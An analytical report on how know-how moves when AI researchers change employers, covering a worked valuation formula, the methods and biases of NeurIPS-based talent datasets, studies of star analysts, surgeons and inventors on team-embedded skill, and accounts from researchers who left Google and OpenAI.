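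Companies pay as if researchers' skill determines which of them leads in AI. Google spent more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, along with part of the team at his start-up. In June 2026, Axios reported that Shazeer was leaving for OpenAI. But the price also covers a famous researcher's ability to attract other recruits.

Skill probably matters most among laboratories that already have the chips. The same researcher would save less money for a rival with a tenth of the computing power, because that rival spends less to begin with, though good judgment may matter more to a team with little computing power to waste on mistakes.

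### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a quarter on computing power, and a recruit tells it about a method that cuts the computing power it needs to a third. The laboratory would have found the method itself two quarters later. Over those two quarters it can do $2 billion worth of work for about $0.67 billion, so it saves about $1.33 billion. In general,

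V = S × (1 − 1/k) × T × p

where V is the saving, S the quarterly spending that the method affects, k the factor by which the method stretches computing power (here 3), T the number of quarters gained, and p the chance that the new employer gets the method to work. The figure of $1.33 billion assumes that p is 1 and that no other route would have delivered the method sooner. Both assumptions are generous.

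| Change to the example | Saving |
|---|---|
| None | $1.33 billion |
| A paper or rumour would have brought the method after one quarter | $0.67 billion |
| The new employer has an even chance of getting it to work | $0.67 billion |
| The method affects only 40% of the spending | $0.53 billion |
| All three of the changes above | $0.13 billion |
| The method cuts computing power by 10% instead of two-thirds | $0.20 billion |
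| The laboratory spends $100 million a quarter | $0.13 billion |

Three ordinary doubts can together reduce the value by nine-tenths. RAND's report supports the doubt about p, because a stolen recipe is of little use to a group without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out.

It is also exceptional for one method to cut the computing power needed by a factor of three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by about that much each year. Amodei puts the fall in cost at roughly fourfold a year. The recruit in the example therefore brings, in one method, about as much improvement as the whole field normally finds in a year. At a threefold yearly rate, one quarter's progress cuts the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.32. A recruit who knew everything the field would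 discover in the next quarter would save the laboratory about $240 million over that quarter.

The formula can also give too low a figure. A laboratory with a better method may keep spending $1 billion a quarter and train a stronger model instead. Matching that model without the method would have taken $3 billion a quarter, or $4 billion extra over the two quarters. The $4 billion is an upper limit, because the laboratory might not have chosen to spend that much or been able to buy the chips.

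The value of a recruit's judgment has to be estimated separately because it accrues over time. Suppose a recruit's advice lets a team avoid 5% of its experiments, and the team spends $200 million a quarter on them. That saves $10 million a quarter for as long as the recruit stays and is right. The savings would take more than three years to equal the $130 million from the heavily discounted secret, but no publication would end them.

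When a researcher leaves for a rival, the old employer keeps the method and loses only its lead and the work the researcher would have done next, so its loss differs from the rival's gain. Adding up the secrets that each departing researcher knows can also overestimate the loss, because if two colleagues have already taken a fact to the same rival, a third adds nothing by bringing it again.

### When AI systems do the research

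AI systems now do much of the work through which researchers used to acquire this knowledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code and running experiments.

As a result, agents now supply some of the know-how that researchers used to get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI can tell, they did not take their questions to other people. Meta's engineers learned this kind of troubleshooting on call. Researchers who leave now take less of this knowledge with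 them, and rivals with good agents of their own need it less.

Agents have taken over much less of the judgment. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning is a minimal share of what the agents write. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *rTaste* (2026) cites an assessment in which the evaluator METR found no evidence that agents set research agendas or budgets at four frontier laboratories.

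Direct tests support this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which frontier agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They misjudged what was worth publishing and were poor at abandoning approaches that weren't working. The sample is tiny, and the graders were the papers' own authors, who may have preferred their own approach. *IdeaTaste* (2026) is a much larger study, with over 90,000 AI proposals from six models in four research areas. The proposals reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that research communities pursue, and were weakest on concrete approaches. Matching other people's ideas is an odd test of originality, but expert reviewers who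 did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to those that matched no human paper.

There is better evidence that experiment logs can hold part of a researcher's judgment. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports a test in which models predicted the results of AI experiments before anyone ran them. The test used more than 2,600 records, representing over 171,000 hours of work on Nvidia H100 chips. Lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27, and such lessons could help more than switching models. Lessons from other settings also helped. When the models chose which experiments to run, the best improvement they found was 11.6% larger with lessons from other settings and 15.8% larger with lessons from the same setting.

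If this holds at a frontier laboratory, a record of failed trials is worth more to a thief than it used to be. A person could remember only the main lessons and might need months to study the full record, but a rival's AI system could use all of it at once. Security officers would then have more reason to worry about copied logs than about what former colleagues remember.

The gap between the most and least valuable departures should also widen. An engineer who can keep long training runs from failing has less to offer a rival than a few years ago. Someone who decides what hundreds of AI agents work on may have more to offer, since each decision now directs far more work. That advantage could be temporary too. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and if such a system can choose its own experiments well, the lab will still have much of a researcher's judgment in the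 model after the researcher leaves.

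## Counting researchers and their moves with talent datasets

Governments and newspapers use talent datasets to estimate how many researchers leave and where they go. These tables record each researcher's education, current employer and sometimes earlier jobs. The most quoted ones all cover researchers with papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest and most selective AI conferences.

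MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, produced the Global AI Talent Tracker, which covers researchers who published at NeurIPS in 2019 and 2022. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and The Economist and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace have each repeated its study for NeurIPS 2025. Anyone building such a dataset has to choose a population, decide where each person comes from, find out where they work now, and follow them over time. Each step introduces errors, some as large as the changes the press reports.

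### Choosing a population

"AI talent" can mean very different groups. In *Technical Tiers* (2025), the think tank Interface sorted 1.6 million people in 31 countries into non-technical staff, software developers and deep learning specialists. A dataset that mixes the three can show a country gaining AI talent when it is mostly gaining non-technical staff. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) maps the moves of a similarly broad workforce between April 2024 and September 2025. Peng's *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists* describes a much narrower group, a ranking of 100 scientists chosen from nearly 200,000 by their papers and citations. Half of the 100 work in China.

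Conference authors fall in between. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) calls them roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, because NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of papers in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. But the share of papers accepted doesn't show how their authors rank among researchers. If each paper has a one-in-four chance and the decisions are independent, someone who submits ten has a 94% chance of getting at least one accepted. An engineer who keeps training runs going may submit none. The conference also grew from 1,428 papers in 2019 to 5,823 in 2025, so its 2025 authors are a much larger group than its 2019 authors.

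Few teams can look up every author, so most take a sample. In a study of the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019) drew 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames and researched each one. Selecting by surname also includes Americans and Singaporeans of Chinese descent, whom researchers have to remove by hand. *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline* explains that for 2019 MacroPolo instead chose authors at random and ended up with 675. Samples of this size are too small to analyze most countries individually. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* warns that the sample had fewer than 35 people for the whole Middle East.

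The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) took a random sample of 600 papers and included all their authors, almost 4,000 people. Sampling by paper gives prolific authors more weight, since someone with five papers is about four times as likely to appear as someone with one. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers far more people, about 40% of the 25,677 NeurIPS authors. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that these were the authors with full career histories, from first degree to current employer. The histories came from OpenReview, the platform that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers fill in their own profiles. Whether an author is among the missing 60% may depend a lot on where they work.

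### Assigning origin

Nearly every dataset uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin, because degrees are public information and citizenship is not. A Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree from Toronto therefore counts as Canadian, and a Korean who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing counts as Chinese. MacroPolo's 2018 study also used high school data where available, which catches some of these cases. The ranking that Peng describes classifies scientists by descent and counts 65 of its 100 as Chinese, so that figure can't be compared with counts of Chinese-trained researchers, whose first degree is from a university in China.

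MacroPolo wrote that 42% of top-tier researchers in 2022 were "foreign nationals" working in another country, though it had recorded their degrees and not their nationality. People setting visa rules need to know nationality. For tracking the spread of know-how, a researcher's previous employer would be more informative than nationality or first degree, because a first degree teaches basics such as linear algebra and not how to train a frontier model. The headline figures leave out previous employers.

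### Assigning an employer

The affiliation printed on a paper is easy to collect, but it may be out of date by the time the conference meets, and a researcher may list two. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analysed every accepted paper at NeurIPS 2025 and counted each affiliation, so a professor who also works for a company counts towards both. By that method, Tsinghua came first, Google second and Peking University third, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Carnegie Endowment's ranking for the same conference has Peking first, Tsinghua second and the South Korean institute KAIST third. Google led Carnegie's 2022 ranking, and it has since slipped by one place or by several, depending on how the compiler treats second jobs and missing profiles.

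Online profiles give a fuller record of a career, but people update them late or not at all. LinkedIn's coverage of China is also a problem. The OECD's methodological note *LinkedIn data* describes a rule that a country normally qualifies only if LinkedIn covers at least 40% of its labour force, and AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) warned of thin coverage in China and India. A researcher who moves from California to Beijing may stop updating a profile that few people there would read. The dataset then still places that person in California, so it undercounts the moves that a security officer is looking for.

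### Following people over time

Most published figures compare where researchers took their first degree with where they work now, so they include moves that happened twenty years ago. Carnegie Endowment reports that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These are lifetime balances, not one year's migration, and they would be much the same if nobody had moved in 2025. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the share working in the US as 34.2%, which is about 3,500 people in a sample of 10,280. About 13%, or 1,340, took their first degree there. The difference is close to Carnegie's 2,145, and the same subtraction for China gives roughly the reported loss.

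The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the US, only one had gone the other way. It would be a similar mistake to conclude from this widely quoted ratio that hardly anybody leaves the US for China, because it doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers return. In Carnegie Endowment's data, the "one" is an American-trained researcher working in China. A Chinese researcher who comes home from California is counted as a Chinese-trained researcher in China, just like a colleague who never left.

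Measuring moves requires tracking the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) did this in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, using MacroPolo's 2019 sample, which Sheehan had helped to build. Of the 675 authors in the sample, exactly 100 were Chinese-trained researchers at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries. That is a loss of about 2.3% a year.

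A hundred people is a small sample. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion p observed in n people:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Of the 100 researchers in the sample, 87% stayed in the US, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 92%. Another 10% went to China, with an interval of about 6% to 17%. Sheehan and Zhuang compare their result with a historical stay rate of around 90% for Chinese researchers who came to the US for doctorates. Since 90% lies inside the first interval, the follow-up can't show whether departures have become more common, though it does rule out a mass exodus of this group.

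The interval accounts only for sampling error. If five of the 87 had already moved without updating their pages, the stay rate would be 82%. The 100 had all published at NeurIPS by 2019, so their choices may not predict those of someone who finished a doctorate in 2025 and faces different visa rules and a much stronger Chinese job market. Six of the 87 were still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The website China AI Atlas points out that in growing fields, recent graduates outnumber older ones, and many have not yet had to decide whether to return. A fair comparison would match people by years since their doctorate.

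Headcounts also give every researcher equal weight. The ten who went to China include two start-up founders, two people in leading positions at large technology companies and five professors. One founder is Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models. The follow-up does not record what any of the ten knew about training a frontier model when they left. Nor does it record such knowledge for the 41 who now work at US companies, more than half of them at seven giants, including Google, Meta and Nvidia.

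### What the NeurIPS counts show

| | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, The Economist | 2025, Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 51% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 37% | 41% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Chinese-trained researchers who work in China | 37% | 58% (The Economist's figure) | 57% | 68% | 69% |

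In both counts for 2025, more authors worked in China than in the US, the reverse of 2022. There were also more lead authors in China (2,152) than in the US (1,810), according to The Economist's interactive edition. These are the newest figures because NeurIPS 2026 doesn't take place until this December.

The columns are not fully comparable, so changes are safe to quote only within one series. MacroPolo put the US share in 2022 at 42%, while Carnegie Endowment gives 46% for the same year, although it says it kept MacroPolo's method. Perhaps the two handled incomplete records differently. Subtracting Carnegie Endowment's 2025 figure from MacroPolo's 2022 figure gives a fall of 8 points in the US share, while Carnegie Endowment's own series gives a fall of 12.

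For 2025, the two studies' estimates of the share working in China differ by four percentage points. Carnegie Endowment's 41% has a margin of error of only about one point. The Economist's margin is wider than its sample of 4,000 names suggests, because co-authors often work in the same country. It would be 1.5 points if co-authors' locations were unrelated, and nearly 4 points if every paper came from a single country, which would give an effective sample of 600.

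The 60% of authors whom Carnegie Endowment left out matter more. If 35% of them work in China, the share for the whole conference would be 37%, which is The Economist's figure. The Economist searched for its authors by hand as well as with AI, and did not need them to have complete profiles. Its estimate is noisier but probably less biased, apart from the extra weight it gives to prolific authors. A fair summary is that around 40% of the conference's authors work in China, more than in the US.

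The studies disagree on whether American AI research has come to rely more or less on Chinese-trained people since 2022. Their share at US institutions was 27% in 2019 and 38% in 2022, according to Sheehan and Zhuang and to KrASIA. The Economist puts it at about 35% in 2025, about the same as the share with an American first degree. Carnegie Endowment reports that it rose by 4 points after 2022. The share is clearly large, but its recent change is too uncertain to base policy on.

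A group's share can also fall while its number rises. Chinese-trained researchers at US institutions made up about 16% of all authors in 2019 (27% of 59%) and, on The Economist's figures, about 11% in 2025. But the conference accepted four times as many papers in 2025, so unless papers now have far fewer authors, there are nearly three times as many of these researchers. China has been adding researchers faster than the US has, mainly because more of its graduates never leave, but the US has not been losing its Chinese-trained researchers.

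The data firm Digital Science counts a broader group, active AI researchers, and finds 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the US, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The Economist, also using Digital Science's data, reports that 47% of China's researchers are students, against about 30% in the West. If the Western share holds for the US, excluding students leaves about 27,000 researchers in China and 10,000 in the US. China would then have about 2.8 times as many researchers as the US, down from 3.6 times.

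### The unsigned "version 3.0"

A web page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled version 3.0, contradicts everything in the table. According to the page, only 11% of Chinese-trained researchers remain in China and 72% work in the US. The page is on what used to be MacroPolo's archive site. In January 2026 the site still carried a closing notice saying MacroPolo would publish no new work there. Later that year the site described itself as an independent research platform, and its pages named no authors.

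Several of the numbers look like old results with new labels. In 2019, 11% was the share of all sampled authors who worked in China, while 37% of Chinese-trained authors worked there. The page's figure for US institutions, 59%, is also the 2019 result. The page gives 38% as the share of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 who had studied in China, which matches the 2022 share among researchers at US institutions only. The site's front page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives 47% instead.

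The sample is also implausible. The page describes collecting every author on 9,087 papers from three conferences, but reports only 4,622 people, or about one for every two papers. NeurIPS 2025 alone had more than four authors per paper. The site's method page, *AI Research Talent Data*, attributes the 4,622 to NeurIPS 2024 alone, which would still be little more than one author per paper. These figures have no named author and no dataset behind them, and should not be used. The real third edition is the Carnegie Endowment's "AI Talent v3.0".

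### People who stop publishing

Even a complete count of conference authors would miss many people who train frontier models. The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that China's leading companies tend to release their models openly, while America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. These differences raise China's share of conference authors even when no researchers move.

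They also distort return rates. The Economist reports that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12% had returned to China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. These figures seem to conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's stay rate of 87%, partly because The Economist looked at whoever published in each year, including people who had studied outside the US, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed a fixed group. Also, a researcher who joins OpenAI and stops publishing disappears from The Economist's count but would still be one of Sheehan and Zhuang's 87.

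A rough calculation shows how much of the rise in the return rate could come from researchers abroad who stop publishing. Suppose there are 1,000 Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees, of whom 120 have returned. For the return rate to reach 28% with no further moves, nearly two-thirds of the 880 abroad would have to stop publishing, leaving about 309 visible. That is too many to be believable, so real returns have almost certainly risen as well. But if a third of those abroad stopped publishing, the apparent return rate would rise from 12% to 17% without anyone moving.

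The few available lists of laboratory staff show how little the conference figures reveal about them.

| Group | Share | What counts as Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 authors at US institutions | about 35% | First degree from a Chinese university |
| 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 | 15% | Any degree from a Chinese institution |
| First staff of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, 2025 | about 50% | A leaked list's description of where they came from |

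All three figures come from The Economist. The GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, which lowers the share with Chinese degrees. If only half of the 483 did technical work, and everyone with a Chinese degree was in that half, the share among technical staff would be 30%. Meta's list covers a small group the company hand-picked. Neither list is enough to support a general claim about frontier laboratories.

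### A dataset of training staff

To show how much know-how moves, a dataset would need to start with the people who train the models and include fields that conference data lack.

| Field | Why it matters | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Role and projects | Separates someone who chose the data mixture from someone who designed the website | Contributor lists, laboratory records |
| Start and end dates | Shows whether a person was there when a method was new | Payroll |
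| Previous and next employer | Records the move itself | Profiles, checked by hand |
| Everyone who stayed | Without them, no rate of departure can be calculated | Payroll |
| Nationality and each degree, separately | Visa rules depend on nationality, and training on the degrees | Laboratory or immigration records |

Outsiders can start with the contributor lists that some companies publish with their models, as one study did for DeepSeek. Comparing successive lists shows which names are new and which are gone. But a missing person may only have worked on something else, and companies decide whom to credit. Anyone compiling a dataset this way would have to check each missing name and mark unresolved cases "unknown" instead of assuming that the person stayed.

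A study needs about 1,800 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between stay rates of 87% and 90%. The group that holds a laboratory's most valuable secrets may be a tiny fraction of that size. A sample of it would be nearly useless, so the dataset would have to include everyone in the group.

Only the laboratories have complete records, and publishing who worked on which method would help rival recruiters and foreign intelligence services. Laboratories also lose track of people after they leave, so someone would have to combine records from several employers. A government statistical office or another trusted body could hold the names and release only totals, but even totals can identify people. If two researchers left one laboratory for China in a given year, their former colleagues would know who they were.

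## Separating what moves with one person from what stays with a team

Even a perfect record of who moved would not show how much know-how moved with them. Portable knowledge is knowledge that one person can use fully at a new employer. Team-embedded knowledge works only with particular colleagues, code, data or equipment, so a recruit who leaves those behind may be unable to repeat their best work. The difference affects a hire's value. In the earlier worked example, a recruit's method saved a laboratory $1.33 billion over two quarters. If the recruit spent the first quarter rebuilding tools that the method needs, half that saving would be lost.

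To make a first guess at what a candidate would bring, an employer can pick one of their past successes and ask whether they could repeat it on another company's cluster, with public code and different data, or without the two or three colleagues who also worked on it, considering each change separately. Candidates can answer in general terms without revealing a former employer's secrets, but research on an earlier group of highly paid recruits suggests that their answers may be too confident.

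### Analysts, surgeons and inventors

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) studied 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Stars were analysts whom professional investors had voted among the best in their industry, and fewer than 5% of analysts qualified in 1996. Most stars who changed banks stayed in New York, followed the same industry and served the same clients, so little else about their work changed. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street, 85% believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

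After a move, however, performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The fall was steepest for analysts who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Those who moved between similar banks recovered after two years, and the performance of those who moved up often did not fall at all. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour.

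In the journal paper *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda separate analysts who moved alone from those who brought colleagues. The solo movers were among those who declined most, while those who came with colleagues had no significant decline. Analysts were not randomly assigned to these groups, so banks may have agreed to hire whole teams only for the strongest candidates. The investors' votes that determine analysts' rankings also partly reflect a bank's sales staff and reputation, which have no close equivalent in model training. An analyst who drops from first place to third is still very good, and the study does not show whether a recruit is better than whoever the employer would otherwise have hired, which is what a laboratory needs to know.

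Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, compared the same people in different workplaces at about the same time. Their data covered more than 38,000 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. In simplified form, Huckman and Pisano estimated

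log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bH + cE + controls

where p is the chance that a patient dies in hospital, H is the number of bypass operations the surgeon performed at that hospital in the previous quarter, and E is the number performed elsewhere. The controls include the patient's condition and the past death rates of the surgeon and the hospital. If practice helped a surgeon equally everywhere, b and c would be the same. In fact, an increase of one standard deviation in H went with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the chance of death, which averaged 1.8%. The same increase in E went with a fall of only 0.01 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

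Surgeons may do better at hospitals where they know the staff, or hospitals may give the best nurses and anaesthetists to surgeons who bring them a lot of business. When Huckman and Pisano allowed for the second explanation, the difference between b and c was no longer statistically significant. *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* (Chen, 2021) gives more support to the first. For two heart procedures, a one-standard-deviation increase in the time the operating doctor and the ward doctors had worked together cut deaths within 30 days by 10–14%.

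Most of a surgeon's skill seems to move with them between hospitals. Huckman and Pisano calculate that if all these surgeons had moved their patients to their main hospital, Pennsylvania would have had about 12 fewer deaths a year out of 598. But these surgeons already worked regularly at each hospital, whereas a new recruit starts with no experience of the workplace. Bypass surgery is also much more standardized than a frontier training run.

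In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) isolated the effect of losing a particular colleague. Using American tax and patent records, they found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and matched each to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications. They then compared the two groups' co-inventors. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors of those who had died were earning 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15% lower.

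Other inventors at the same employer did not suffer, so the damage came from losing a partner rather than from disruption at the firm. The loss was larger for pairs who had worked together longer. Further tests suggested that the value of a partnership builds up over joint projects rather than coming from a lucky match at the start. Most of the missing patents were ones the pair would have produced together. The survivors' patent count fell by about 9% overall, but by only about 3% when Jaravel and colleagues left out patents shared with the person who died.

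This is the most convincing of the three designs because early deaths have little to do with a surviving colleague's career prospects. It remains an imperfect guide to resignations because someone who resigns can still advise former colleagues. But rival laboratories are unlikely to let their researchers keep developing secret methods together, so a resignation probably ends most of the joint work.

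The inventor study also complicates the lesson from Wall Street. Inventors who lost a lower-paid partner had no significant loss of earnings, although the estimates are imprecise. If AI research is similar, a senior researcher could move without junior colleagues and do nearly as well, while a junior researcher who moved without a mentor might achieve much less.

### What a recruit would have to rebuild

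None of these studies covers people who train AI models, and those people leave different things behind when they change jobs. The times in the table are rough estimates because nobody has measured them. They assume an experienced engineer who already has chips and a few capable colleagues.

| Part of the work | Could one person rebuild it? | Rough time | What else they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
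| Cluster software | Mostly, starting from public libraries | 2–6 months, then constant upkeep | Reliable machines and people who can diagnose hardware faults |
| Data pipelines | The code, but not the exact dataset | 1–3 months for the code, longer for a good mixture | Storage, licences for private data, trial runs |
| Record of failed experiments | Only the main lessons | Days to write those down, a year or more to recreate the rest | A great deal of experiment compute |
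| Evaluation suites | The software, and some of the private questions | Weeks for the software, 3–6 months for good new questions | Subject experts, and older models to score for comparison |
| Division of labour | No | 6–12 months | Specialists, and someone who understands how their work fits together |
| Habits of review | The written rules, but not the willingness to follow them | One or two full training runs | Colleagues who trust one another, and authority to stop a run |

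Cluster software spreads a training run over many chips, saves its progress and restarts it after failures. Much of it is public, but a laboratory that adapts public code has to do a lot of maintenance. Course slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describe the laboratory's modified copy of torchtitan, an open training library. Engineers there brought in outside changes 46 times in seven weeks. Any change could alter the random numbers that a run depends on, so each time the engineers repeat 50 training steps and check that the results match the old ones exactly. If they don't match, someone has to find out which change was responsible.

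Cluster software also goes out of date. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the system it had used for GPT-4. A recruit who remembered every detail of the older system would still have had to redesign parts of it for a larger model. The ability to design such a system is therefore more useful to a new employer than a detailed memory of one version.

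With data, the files are harder to replace than the code. A recruit may remember that a source made up 10% of the mixture but not which documents survived the filters. According to slides from Argonne National Laboratory, if the software joins sources end to end, their order becomes another setting to tune. Collecting the same web pages again can also change the data enough that nobody can repeat an earlier run exactly.

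Failed experiments are the most expensive part to recreate, because the new employer must pay for the computing power again. Evaluation suites cost less to rebuild, but a team learns little from a new test until it has scored several older models on it. The old employer keeps years of such scores.

The division of labour matters more as teams grow. In Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025), Nick Joseph, who moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, says that very few people understand the whole system, from how a model learns down to how bytes should move between machines. Large teams rely on specialists in areas such as splitting a model across chips. A specialist may be the best in the world at one part of the job but unable to run the rest.

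Fedotkin (2025), in *OpenAI engineers*, reports that the company's engineers thought 5–10 people could retrain GPT-4 from scratch, although hundreds had worked on the original. Those 5–10 people would be working inside OpenAI, with software and methods from the GPT-4.5 project. Much of what the original team had to work out was by then in the company's own systems, which departing researchers leave behind, so the estimate doesn't show that so few people could do the same elsewhere.

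Review habits are partly written rules, such as Argonne's 50-step check, which any laboratory could copy. It is harder to get a team to halt an expensive run because one colleague has doubts about a graph. Joseph thinks culture helps explain why some established laboratories with plenty of talent and money were slow to build large language models, since their researchers were used to working on independent projects rather than shared infrastructure. Their scepticism about scaling laws was another reason.

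AI agents should speed up work on cluster software and data pipelines the most, because this work is largely writing and testing code. They help less when a team lacks a licence, computing power or trust between colleagues.

### The argument from shared tools

A critic could reply that AI researchers' skills transfer more easily between employers than those of bankers or surgeons. Engineers at many companies use PyTorch, the most popular open library for building models. They train similar transformers and read the same papers, and many of them know one another. A recruit from a rival should therefore recognise most of what they find on the first day.

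*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. It uses more than 460 million job records to follow AI workers between some 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired from companies that had invested heavily in AI. The gain was two to three times the equivalent gain from ordinary information technology, after allowing for the number of workers.

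But the gain was large only when recruits came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments, and small otherwise. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the first kind of company producing generalists, who can connect a model to the data and the business around it. Most companies in the study use AI but do not train frontier models, so the gain may be a different size at frontier laboratories. The point about generalists probably still applies, because it fits what Joseph says about specialists. If so, the typical employee's skills become less portable as a frontier laboratory grows, even if everyone keeps using PyTorch.

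The analysts' performance fell after a move even though they had shared tools and still followed the same industries for the same clients. Tools common to both employers probably shorten the time a recruit needs to become useful.

### Accounts from people who moved

Yi Tay trained language models at Google on the company's own chips and internal software, then left to co-found a start-up called Reka. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, he recalls struggling for the first few months with pip, git and Docker, which most engineers elsewhere use every day but Google often did not. His favourite Google code was available outside the company, but it had little support there and was hard to use for colleagues who had never worked at Google. Reka chose PyTorch, which suited almost everyone on the team except Tay.

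Reka had more trouble with its machines than with its software. It rented clusters from several providers, and some of them failed every few hours. The team had to write its own tools for monitoring runs and saving their progress, and it installed its own file system. At Google, someone had once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and the run never failed.

Tay's judgment carried over much better. Reka could not afford to test each choice at several sizes, as Google would have done, so the team changed many settings at once and relied on instinct. It needed only a few short trial runs before training its 7-billion and 21-billion-parameter models. By Tay's account, Reka matched Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 in less than a year. Its experienced people had evidently brought enough knowledge to replace much of the testing a newcomer would need.

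This does not show what one person can do alone, because several of Tay's colleagues had also trained strong models in earlier jobs. GPT-3.5 was also well behind the frontier when Tay wrote in March 2024, and catching up with an older model is easier than competing with the newest one.

Tay returned to his former manager after a year and a half, as he explains in *Returning to Google DeepMind*. He then helped build a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore* (2026). This fits the finding that analysts who moved to better-equipped banks did not decline, although Tay was also returning to people and systems he already knew.

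Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group, so they kept many of their colleagues but not their code. Joseph describes building a new system for distributed training and writing tools to find out where runs across many machines were losing time. The team even worked out the layout of its cloud provider's data centres so that it could use the chips better. Anthropic still had to rebuild its tools, but from the start it had people who knew what to build.

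Both accounts come from companies that produced good models. People whose start-ups failed because they lacked their old employer's systems have less reason to write about it, so leaving a team probably sets researchers back more than these accounts suggest.

### Signs that knowledge is team-embedded

Before making an offer, an employer can partly judge how much a candidate's success depended on their team. A candidate whose best results all involve the same two people may depend on them, especially if one is more senior. Someone who has succeeded at only one employer, using only its internal tools, hasn't had to show that they can do the same work elsewhere. A candidate who can explain what colleagues contributed, and how the candidate would manage without that help, is a safer choice than one who describes the whole project as their own.

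Recruits who ask a new employer to hire their former colleagues may need them to do their best work. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. After the bankruptcy, those who had depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents. Former collaborators often moved to a new employer together, and those who did became more productive. But a recruit may also just want friends or allies in the new office, so the employer can ask what each person would do and what would go wrong without them. An answer as specific as "she knows when to restart a run" describes a real dependence, which "we work well together" does not.

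A recruit who spends the first few months rebuilding old tools also needs watching. The rebuilding may be necessary because the new laboratory lacks something essential, as Reka did. But Groysberg and colleagues found that stars are slow to give up methods that made them successful, so the recruit may be replacing software that already works. If existing staff soon adopt the rebuilt tool, they can keep what they learn from it, but if only the recruit can use it after six months, the laboratory will lose it when that person leaves. The recruit could leave fairly soon, since about 65% of the star analysts left their new banks within five years.

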